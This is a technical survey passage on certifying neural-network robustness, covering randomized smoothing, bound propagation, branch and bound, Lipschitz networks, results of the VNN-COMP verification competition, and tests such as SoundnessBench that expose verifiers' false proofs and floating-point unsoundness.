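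Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, while many threat models limit the change to each colour value. If all d values change by e, the total change has ℓ2 length e√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to R/√d per value. ImageNet classifiers usually receive images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so √d is about 388, seven times as large as for CIFAR-10.

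| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colour values d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| Change per value covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ2 radius needed to cover 2/255 per value | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8/255 per value | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 does not cover even a change of one brightness step in every colour value. Covering two steps requires a radius of 3.04, and Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3.0. Covering eight steps with N = 100,000 would require a σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white, and a network can hardly recognise anything under that much noise.

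Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise, since a person can recognise a noisy hummingbird more easily at high resolution than at low. They prove a version of this claim for a classifier that first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging turns noise of 2σ in the large image into noise of σ in the small one, so the large-image classifier can use twice the noise, and its certified ℓ2 radius doubles. The large image has four times as many values, so √d also doubles, and the guaranteed change per value stays the same.

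Impossibility theorems from 2020 extend the problem to other noise distributions. Changing the shape of the noise does not help, as a simplified argument shows. Suppose a certificate has to cover every change that moves each colour value up or down by e. Each such change has length e√d. If a classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change, the noise masks the change only if its spread in that direction is comparable to e√d. Averaged over all such changes, the variance of the noise along the change equals its average variance per colour value. The typical noise in each value must therefore grow in proportion to e√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, the typical standard deviation per value has to be at least about e√d·√(1 − p)/2 for a vote share p.

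This argument assumes that the noise is independent of the image and that the certificate uses only the vote share, so the certificate must hold for every possible base classifier. A method that uses more information about the network can avoid the limit. The limit applies to what smoothing can prove, and a smoothed network may withstand larger changes per pixel than its certificate covers.

### Tighter confidence intervals

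Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, try to get more from the same votes. The usual program treats all the votes that the leading class does not win as if they went to a single rival. It abstains on an image where the leading class has 45% of the votes, even if the runner-up has only 30%. A more general formula uses both shares:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

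where p_A is a lower bound on the leading class's share and p_B an upper bound on the share of every rival. With exact shares of 45% and 30%, the radius is 0.20σ.

The program must bound many shares at once. The standard Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of classes, so each ImageNet class gets a failure probability of only one in a million. Delattre and colleagues use the initial batch of votes to merge unlikely classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups. If the remaining 25% of the votes in the example are spread over 998 classes, three groups are enough, and the radius at N = 10,000 rises from about 0.14σ to about 0.16σ.

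Delattre and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with N = 10,000. The usual method performs better when the network is confident under noise, and the full Bonferroni correction performs better when the votes are spread out. Grouping the classes nearly matches the better method in each case and outperforms both in between. They present these results as curves without a numerical summary, and describe the gains as slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They also warn against a shortcut in earlier work that gives α/2 to each of the two leading classes, because a counterexample shows that the resulting intervals can fail more often than α allows.

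The same paper derives a larger radius from the network's local Lipschitz constant, its maximum sensitivity near the input. The dimension argument excludes this kind of additional information. But searching for the steepest change only estimates the constant, and the true value may be higher. For one 110-layer network, the estimate was 19, while multiplying the layers' constants gave a valid upper bound of about 10 billion. Delattre and colleagues therefore present the larger radius as an approximation that helps explain the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, not as a guarantee.

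The Clopper–Pearson interval usually fails less often than α permits, because a vote count is a whole number. Voráček corrects this by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring counts, which makes the failure probability exactly α. He proves that no valid interval for vote counts is better. When all votes agree, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/N). At the median value W = 0.5, the ceiling rises only slightly, from 1.50σ to 1.55σ for N = 100 and from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for N = 100,000. The radius also comes to depend partly on a random number unrelated to the image, and an operator who redraws W until the radius is large enough loses the guarantee.

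### Fewer samples per decision

An operator who only needs to know whether an image is robust at one fixed radius can use even fewer samples. Most images have vote shares far from the threshold, so a fixed budget of 100,000 samples is more than they need. Voráček calculates that if the true vote share is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the probability of a wrong decision with 1,000 samples is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

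With an ordinary confidence interval, the program cannot look at the votes and then decide whether to continue, because each look adds another chance of error. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) divides α equally between a few stages with increasing sample sizes. At each stage, the program certifies the image, gives up or draws a larger sample. Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − α, all contain the true vote share. One version applies the betting method described earlier to the vote share, so the program can stop after any vote.

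The table shows the average number of network evaluations per decision on CIFAR-10, at α = 0.001.

| ℓ2 radius | Sampling in stages | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

Betting reduced the average time at radius 0.5 from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. Its guarantee is as strong as that of the usual method, so an operator has little reason to use a fixed number of samples for this task. The number of samples still varies widely between images around the average of 531, and a service with a strict time limit has to abstain on the borderline cases. Stopping early also doesn't increase the largest radius that a given number of samples can certify, since a radius of 2σ takes at least 301 votes under any of these schemes. Estimating the vote share precisely still takes many samples. Narrowing it to an interval of width 0.01 took about 200,000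 per image, compared with about 770,000 for the staged method.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the certification step to a single network evaluation by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate in advance on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and set a threshold on the network's score that few noisy copies of the images that failed certification exceed. In operation, the program adds noise to an incoming image once and approves the answer if the score is above the threshold. Determining the answer takes another 50 evaluations.

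The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the program approves attacker-changed answers on at most 5% of inputs, averaged over inputs and calibration sets. α = 0.001 limits the error for each input separately, so the 5% is a different kind of limit, not a looser version of the same one. Some classes of image can have a much higher error rate, and the guarantee no longer holds if the original images stop resembling the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses such as monitoring or auditing large datasets, where occasional errors are tolerable.

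On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the quick test used 51 evaluations, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing. At radius 0.14 it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. At radius 0.5 it approved 29%, compared with 55%. Running the full certificate on every image that the quick test rejected raised the approval rate at radius 0.14 to 72%, but it also raised the average number of evaluations to 829.

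The size of the calibration set also limits the radius that can be certified. To protect against changes of size r, the false approval rate on the calibration images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The method counts one extra false approval as a safety margin, so with 500 images the rate cannot fall below 0.2%. This is above the limit for radius 0.75, so no threshold is strict enough there, and the published results have no entry for that radius. Reaching it would take at least 1,200 calibration images, or a variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each image. With 20,000 copies per calibration image, this variant approved 39% of images at radius 0.75 on a larger network, compared with 60% for full smoothing.

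## Recomputing a verifier's certificate for the available computing time

A deterministic verifier's results depend on its computing time, much as the certified radius in randomized smoothing grows with the number of noisy copies. A search that takes a thousand seconds usually proves more images robust than a check that takes a fraction of a second, though both can be sound, so the same network can have several certified accuracies. Anyone who uses a published figure therefore needs to know which method and time limit produced it, and how many images the verifier left undecided.

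### Why interval bounds are loose

A network small enough to check by hand shows what the fastest method misses. It has one input x and two hidden neurons. Its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, is

m(x) = 0.15 + ReLU(1 + x) − ReLU(1 + 0.8x).

The original input is x = 0, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1 in either direction. Interval bound propagation puts the first neuron between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second between 0.92 and 1.08. Combining the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second gives a lower bound on the margin of

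0.15 + 0.9 − 1.08 = −0.03.

The bound is negative, so the verifier cannot certify the input, even though the network is robust there. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin is 0.15 + 0.2x, which never falls below 0.13. The bound is too low because it combines a value of 0.9 for the first neuron, which occurs only at x = −0.1, with a value of 1.08 for the second, which occurs only at x = 0.1.

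Intervals lose this dependence because they describe a layer as a box. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines a box by a centre and a separate width for each neuron. The loss can accumulate with depth. Suppose two neurons u and v can each vary by r in either direction. One layer computes u + v and u − v, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of these results, which gives back u and v. Added constants keep all the ReLUs positive. The true range of each neuron is still r in either direction after the two layers, but the interval bounds on u + v and u − v are 2r in either direction, and so are the bounds on half their sum and half their difference. Every pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten layers the bounds are 32 times too wide for a network that only copies its input.

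Intervals take only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Their looseness also depends on the weights. The function ReLU(1 + 0.2x) − 0.85 has the same margin as the toy network for every x above −1, but intervals give its exact minimum of 0.13. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a general result of this kind, that every network has a close approximation for which intervals work well, although the approximation is likely to be exponentially large. Certified training looks for weights for which the bounds work well. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), interval-based methods currently give the best results in training, even though tighter bounds exist.

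### Linear bounds and their limit

Linear relaxation tracks the dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier neurons instead of fixed numbers. The verifier starts from the margin and substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until only the input remains. For the toy network this gives 0.15 + 0.2x, and therefore the exact minimum. Linear bounds can certify the input x = 0 up to a radius of 0.75, where the true margin reaches zero, while intervals can certify it only up to 0.083.

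The verifier also needs a range for every hidden neuron. If it computes these ranges with linear bounds too, it must work back to the input from each layer in turn, so the computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A faster variant uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the final scores. To save time, Kaulen and colleagues run intervals alone first, then this variant, then full linear bounds, and stop at the first proof.

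Linear bounds are exact in the toy network because neither ReLU's input changes sign. Removing the constant 1 from both neurons and letting x vary between −1 and 1 gives a harder case:

m(x) = 0.15 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.8x).

The true minimum of the margin is 0.15. When a neuron's input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's upper edge gives ReLU(0.8x) ≤ 0.4x + 0.4. For a lower bound on ReLU(x), the verifier can use any line αx with α between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.85 with α = 1 and −0.25 with the best choice, α = 0.4. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest on common problems and hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN,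 uses gradient ascent to search for good values of α.

No choice of slopes can certify this example, and neither can any other convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately, because such a relaxation must contain the whole triangle for each neuron. At x = 0, the two triangles allow the first neuron to be 0 and the second to be 0.4, which makes the margin −0.25, so more computing time does not help a verifier that uses only this kind of relaxation.

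The same limit affects very simple functions. A network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. A theorem from 2024 shows that every ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has some range of inputs on which even the tightest single-neuron relaxation gives inexact bounds. A suitable network can still have close bounds.

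Relaxations that link several neurons can avoid the limit, but they take more computation. Some use semidefinite programming, which represents products of neuron values as well as the values themselves. In Maleki and Adibi's digit-recognition experiment, the tight verifier used this method and took 156 minutes on its own. Running a linear verifier first cut the total time to 72 minutes and raised the share of inputs certified from 22% to 36%. The linear verifier alone certified 14%, so the two apparently certified almost entirely different inputs. A method with tighter bounds in theory may therefore miss inputs that a simpler one certifies.

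### Branch and bound

A verifier can also avoid the limit by splitting the problem into cases. In the harder toy example, it can split at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs on and the margin is 0.15 + 0.2x. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.15. Linear bounds are exact in each case, so the verifier can prove that the margin is never below 0.15.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem, and if the bound is negative, it splits the range of an input or fixes the sign of one neuron's input. It then computes a bound for each case, discards the cases with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. If the input sign of k neurons is undecided, there can be 2^k cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. Good bounds eliminate most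 cases early, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that link several neurons and uses an exact optimisation solver on some smaller networks.

If any case remains open when time runs out, the verifier has not certified that radius, but it may still be able to certify a smaller one. Brau and colleagues note that repeated calls to a complete verifier can find the largest certifiable radius by bisection. Each call halves the remaining range, so eight calls narrow it to 1/256 of its original width if none times out.

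The competition shows how much branch and bound adds, because one entry, SuperSimple, deliberately omits it. SuperSimple runs an attack, tries linear bounds with fixed and then optimised slopes, and stops. The table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Properties tested | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
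| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Image classifiers from certified training | 60 | 0 | 27 |

SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison slightly favours α,β-CROWN. For the malware classifiers, a user gains almost nothing from the more computationally intensive search. For the image classifiers in the last row, a user would get no proofs without it, although the organisers chose many of those 60 problems for their difficulty.

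Verifiers have become considerably faster on small networks with few inputs. The original ACAS Xu experiments took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a verifier can compute the certified radius from the scores of a single forward pass, without a search. For a linear layer, the constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

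The first toy network shows why multiplying the layers' constants can give a pessimistic result. Its hidden layer has a constant of √(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28 and its output layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 1.81. At x = 0 the margin is 0.15, which gives a certified radius of 0.15/1.81, or 0.083. This is close to the interval result and about a ninth of the true radius. Even the best possible global constant gives a radius of only 0.19, which is still smaller than the true radius. A global constant has to hold everywhere, so it must be 0.8, the rate at which the margin changes between x = −1.25 and x = −1, even though the rate near x = 0 is only 0.2.

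Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict each layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues explain that the certificate still underestimates the distance to the decision boundary wherever the margin grows more slowly than the constant allows. Some networks are designed so that the margin would grow at exactly the maximum rate, which would make the certificate equal the true distance. The restriction also rules out standard attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant.

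Comparing the Lipschitz certificate with bound propagation requires accounting for their different norms. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per colour value. The network of Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at that radius, while the best CIFAR-10 network in the competition report has 66.04% at 2/255 per colour value. The two figures measure different guarantees, because the Lipschitz certificate also covers other changes, such as a larger change concentrated in a few pixels. But if only small changes to each colour value matter, the verifier gives a much higher certified accuracy.

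Computing that figure took up to 1,000 seconds per image, whereas the Lipschitz certificate is available as soon as the network produces its output. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible in real time for networks of interesting size, and convex relaxations too slow even for systems with loose deadlines. An operator can use a slow verifier to assess a network on test images before release, but certifying each new image in operation usually requires a Lipschitz-bounded network or one trained to make interval bounds tight enough.

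### How the time limit changes certified accuracy

For the competition, Kaulen proposed a set of problems from six image classifiers, all trained with certified training. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the images that timed out to those that were certified.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
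|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

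The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has 1,433 timeouts. At 1,000 seconds each, these alone take nearly 400 hours, or more than 16 days on one machine, and produce no certificates.

A shorter time limit can only lower the certified accuracy. Of the 60 problems that Kaulen selected, α,β-CROWN had settled 42 within 1,000 seconds and timed out on the other 18. In the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds per problem, it settled 38, so it failed on at least four it had settled before. Differences in hardware and settings may also have contributed. The choice of verifier had a larger effect. On the same 60 problems, α,β-CROWN produced 27 proofs, second-placed Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6.

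If the verifier records how long each proof took, one run with a long time limit is enough to calculate certified accuracy for every shorter limit. The certified accuracy at t seconds is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within t seconds. An operator with a slower machine would first need to scale up the recorded times. The operator cannot tell from these records how many more proofs a longer limit would produce.

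Kaulen and colleagues found that long time limits often add little to a comparison of training methods. They trained many networks with each method and kept those that no other network beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy (the Pareto front). Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged on CIFAR-10, but Tiny ImageNet required 250 seconds. For two training methods at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and from 1,585 to 227 hours. They describe this as a reduction of more than an order of magnitude, but it is six- to sevenfold. They conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer limits.

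This is good advice for research budgets, but it concerns the order of certified scores, which may differ from that of true robust accuracies. A front can stay unchanged because the extra time settles few images, while many others time out under both limits. The comparison's main results also come from one network design, and a time limit does not affect all designs equally. In the competition data at 2/255, the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one.

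### Reporting the undecided images

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide one's. Counting every timeout as a possible success puts true robust accuracy on the test set at 66.04–72.62% for the standard network and 60.28–74.61% for the wide one. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. The other two pairs also overlap, with ranges of 35.49–36.83% and 34.60–35.92% at 8/255, and 27.81–30.17% and 28.35–32.36% on Tiny ImageNet.

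The upper ends assume that every correctly classified image that the verifier neither certified nor timed out on has a genuine counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list proofs and timeouts for the six networks but do not list counterexamples separately. If the verifier crashed or gave up early on some images, the upper ends should be higher. Without the assumption, the only safe upper limits are the accuracies on unperturbed images, 83.54% and 85.37%. The lower ends assume that every proof is correct, which may not be true if the verifier has a fault.

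Whether the wide network is ahead depends on how many of the timed-out images are robust. If that share is the same for both networks, the wide network leads when it exceeds about 74%. Some evidence suggests the share is high. On the 60 competition problems, the attack in SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, and neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck found more. If quick attacks find most of the vulnerable images, the remaining timeouts are mostly robust. But an image whose counterexample is hard to find would also time out, so these results cannot establish the share.

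Stronger attacks can lower the upper end of each range by 0.01 percentage points for each timed-out image on which they succeed. To prove that the standard network is ahead without further certificates, attacks would have to succeed on at least 858 of the wide network's 1,433 timeouts. A verifier would have to certify at least 1,235 of those timeouts to prove that the wide network is ahead by verification alone.

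A useful report gives the count of each outcome and the conditions of the run. For the standard network, it could read: "True robust accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is between 66.04% and 72.62%; α,β-CROWN proved 6,604 images robust and timed out on 658 after 1,000 seconds each." The report should also name the hardware and the verifier's version, and count crashes and "unknown" answers as undecided. The range applies only to these test images; for new images from the same source, sampling error widens it by roughly one percentage point at each end.

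### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

By 2020, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, verifiers had handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties tested on it. These properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how hard an individual proof is.

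The number of inputs that can vary often matters more than the number of parameters. The competition includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and the two best verifiers settled 20 of 21 properties. For a Tiny ImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 177 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each, proving 139 of them. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of problems, had already removed the images that basic linear bounds could certify.

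Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are still much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. To make verification easier, their designers reduced them to two and three layers and replaced the standard layer normalisation. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, far more than any other entry. No entry found a counterexample, so the competition results don't contradict ACT's proofs, but they don't independently confirm all of them either.

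## Testing the verifier and the deployed arithmetic

A certificate can be false even when the theory behind it is correct. A bug may cause the verifier to report a proof that does not exist. Even without bugs, rounding errors in the verifier's calculations may turn a negative bound positive. Or the proof may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program may round differently and give another answer. Bugs and ordinary rounding errors are accidental, but the most alarming results on deployed networks come from networks deliberately built to obtain false certificates.

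### How a false proof comes to light

Running the network on a false counterexample immediately reveals the error, but detecting a false proof usually requires a genuine counterexample, which nobody may find on a hard problem. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition. No entrant found a counterexample for a set of vision transformers proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, and another verifier, Marabou, reported that it had proved all of the properties. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external optimisation program.

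ACT's 200 transformer proofs in the 2026 competition are also on a 2023 benchmark. Nobody has refuted them, but ACT's results elsewhere are a reason for caution. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, other verifiers proved 64 properties and found counterexamples to the remaining eight. Ladner and colleagues credit ACT with one valid counterexample there and list seven penalties, each for a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

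### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a test with known answers. They trained networks to give a wrong answer at a chosen point near an input, but a correct answer wherever an attack is likely to look. If a verifier then claims that the network is robust around that input, the verifier must be faulty. The method has four steps:

1. Generate random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, each with one of two random labels. For each network, ten inputs receive a planted counterexample and ten do not, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.
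2. Place each counterexample near a corner of the permitted ball, by changing every number by 98–100% of the radius.
3. Train the network on two goals at once. One raises the score of the wrong class at the planted point until it leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier to find. The other is adversarial training on the whole ball.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each and a standard collection of other attacks, and discard every planted counterexample that an attack finds.

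The two training goals conflict because correcting the network at one attacked point can undo the correction at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, not only the newest ones. Of the 260 counterexamples they planted in 26 networks, 206 stayed hidden. These counterexamples occupy very small regions. In two networks they examined, changing each number by less than 0.001 was enough on average to restore the correct answer, while the permitted radii were 0.5 and 0.2.

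Three of the four verifiers tested, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem, produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to ten, depending on the settings. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29, including 19 on the 20 transformer problems. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, although neither could process the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced false proofs because of an error in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. The error affected networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. The library computed correct bounds for these layers only when the windows lay edge to edge, and otherwise gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial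 optimisation program.

Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the bug, agreement between them would have given false reassurance. SuperSimple uses the same library. A second verifier is a better check if it computes its bounds with separate code.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier that runs out of time makes no false claim. Most of the 206 problems ended without a proof or a counterexample. The networks are also small and synthetic. Zhou and colleagues compare them to the artificial inputs that programmers use to trigger crashes in ordinary software. Such tests are useful whenever developers add a new type of layer, because a verifier that is reliable on familiar layers can still be wrong on the new one.

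### What the competition's error counts measure

The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for an undecided problem and deducts 150 points for an incorrect result. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the same scoring for the previous year. One error therefore cancels fifteen correct answers. But a guess still gains points on average if its probability p of being right is above 93.75%, because 10p then exceeds 150(1 − p).

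A "verified" entry in the competition results is not always a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network at many points and searches for extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it can report the property as proved, although a violation may exist at a point it never tried. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it received credit for 115, compared with 54 for SuperSimple, which computes actual bounds. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

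The table shows every entrant with at least one recorded error in the main part of the 2026 competition.

| Entrant | Results counted as correct | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

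The last column combines very different faults. Agate is an early-stage verifier by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers accepted none of them, which probably explains most of the 955 errors. An invalid counterexample is less serious than a false proof, because a user can detect it by running the network once, whereas a false proof may go unnoticed until the system fails.

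Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on the sentence-classifier benchmark and eight were on a version of SoundnessBench that the α,β-CROWN team prepared for the competition. nnenum made 54 of its 58 errors on the same sentence classifiers. These totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how reliable either verifier's proofs are.

Five entrants have no recorded errors: Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. It came second overall, with 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs. Its clean record is strong evidence that the counterexamples are valid, because the organisers ran them themselves. It is weaker evidence that the proofs are correct, because the organisers penalise a proof only if another entrant supplies a valid counterexample. Ordinary benchmarks also tend to miss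 false proofs because, when a property is false, a verifier often finds a counterexample with a quick attack and never runs the code that searches for a proof.

Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples or known answers reduce this blind spot. On the 60 problems in the competition's SoundnessBench, five verifiers each received credit for 14 proofs, the most of any verifier. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty on this benchmark, which its own team created. Another benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on that benchmark.

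### When a counterexample is valid

Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small fixed tolerance. If a property held everywhere in the permitted ball but failed just outside it, one verifier could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for doing so. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and can overturn another entrant's proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the entrant still receives full points, but the counterexample can't overturn a proof.

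Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might no longer be one with a different software version or processor. For example, a network could have a worst-case margin of 0.00003 in exact arithmetic, while a particular program computes −0.00001 at the same input. The proof would then be correct for the mathematical function, and the counterexample would be correct for the program.

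### Rounding inside the proof

A verifier can protect its own calculation from rounding errors with directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the computed interval always contains the exact result. This protection can fail when the verifier passes part of the calculation to an external optimisation program that does not track its rounding errors.

Zombori and colleagues built a network in 2021 to provoke errors of this kind. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity report in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly failed to detect its hidden behaviour, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN detected it every time. They explain that the network affects only verifiers that use some form of optimisation. Verifiers that rely on bound propagation avoid this weakness, though they can still have bugs.

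Lipschitz certificates need only the network's scores and a constant, but rounding can affect both. A common method for finding a layer's largest singular value, power iteration, approaches the value from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. The scores also contain errors. Suppose that every computed score is within e of the exact score, both at the original input and throughout the ball. The computed gap between two scores can then be wrong by up to 2e at the original input, and by another 2e at the altered one. A radius that holds for the computed network is therefore

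(computed gap − 4e) / (√2·L).

This correction can be noticeable in float16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring float16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so storing a score in that range can introduce an error of 1/256, or 0.0039. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, this error reduces the radius from 0.141 to 0.130. A gap of 0.0156 or less gives no certified radius. The storage error is about 8,000 times smaller in the 32-bit format. In both formats, e is larger than the storage error alone because every layer adds rounding errors, and a valid certificate needs a proved limit on their total.

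### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 100, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.3 to 100, then loses the second 0.3 and the 0.4 in the same way, so the total is 100. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets 1 and then 101, which is the exact answer.

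Each neuron adds many products, often hundreds. The order of these additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it may even change between runs. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds are correct for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where they are correct for every output the deployed program might produce.

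Directed rounding alone does not give practical soundness. In the example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first obtains the interval from 101 to 101, which contains the exact answer but excludes the 100 that the deployed program may produce. If the verifier instead works from left to right and rounds outwards at each step, it obtains the interval from 100 to 103, which contains both. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if it always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. They also prove that the guarantee fails in general when the order can vary. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still describe the exact mathematical function and leave out the deployed program's rounding.

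Finding the worst order is difficult too. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest total, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

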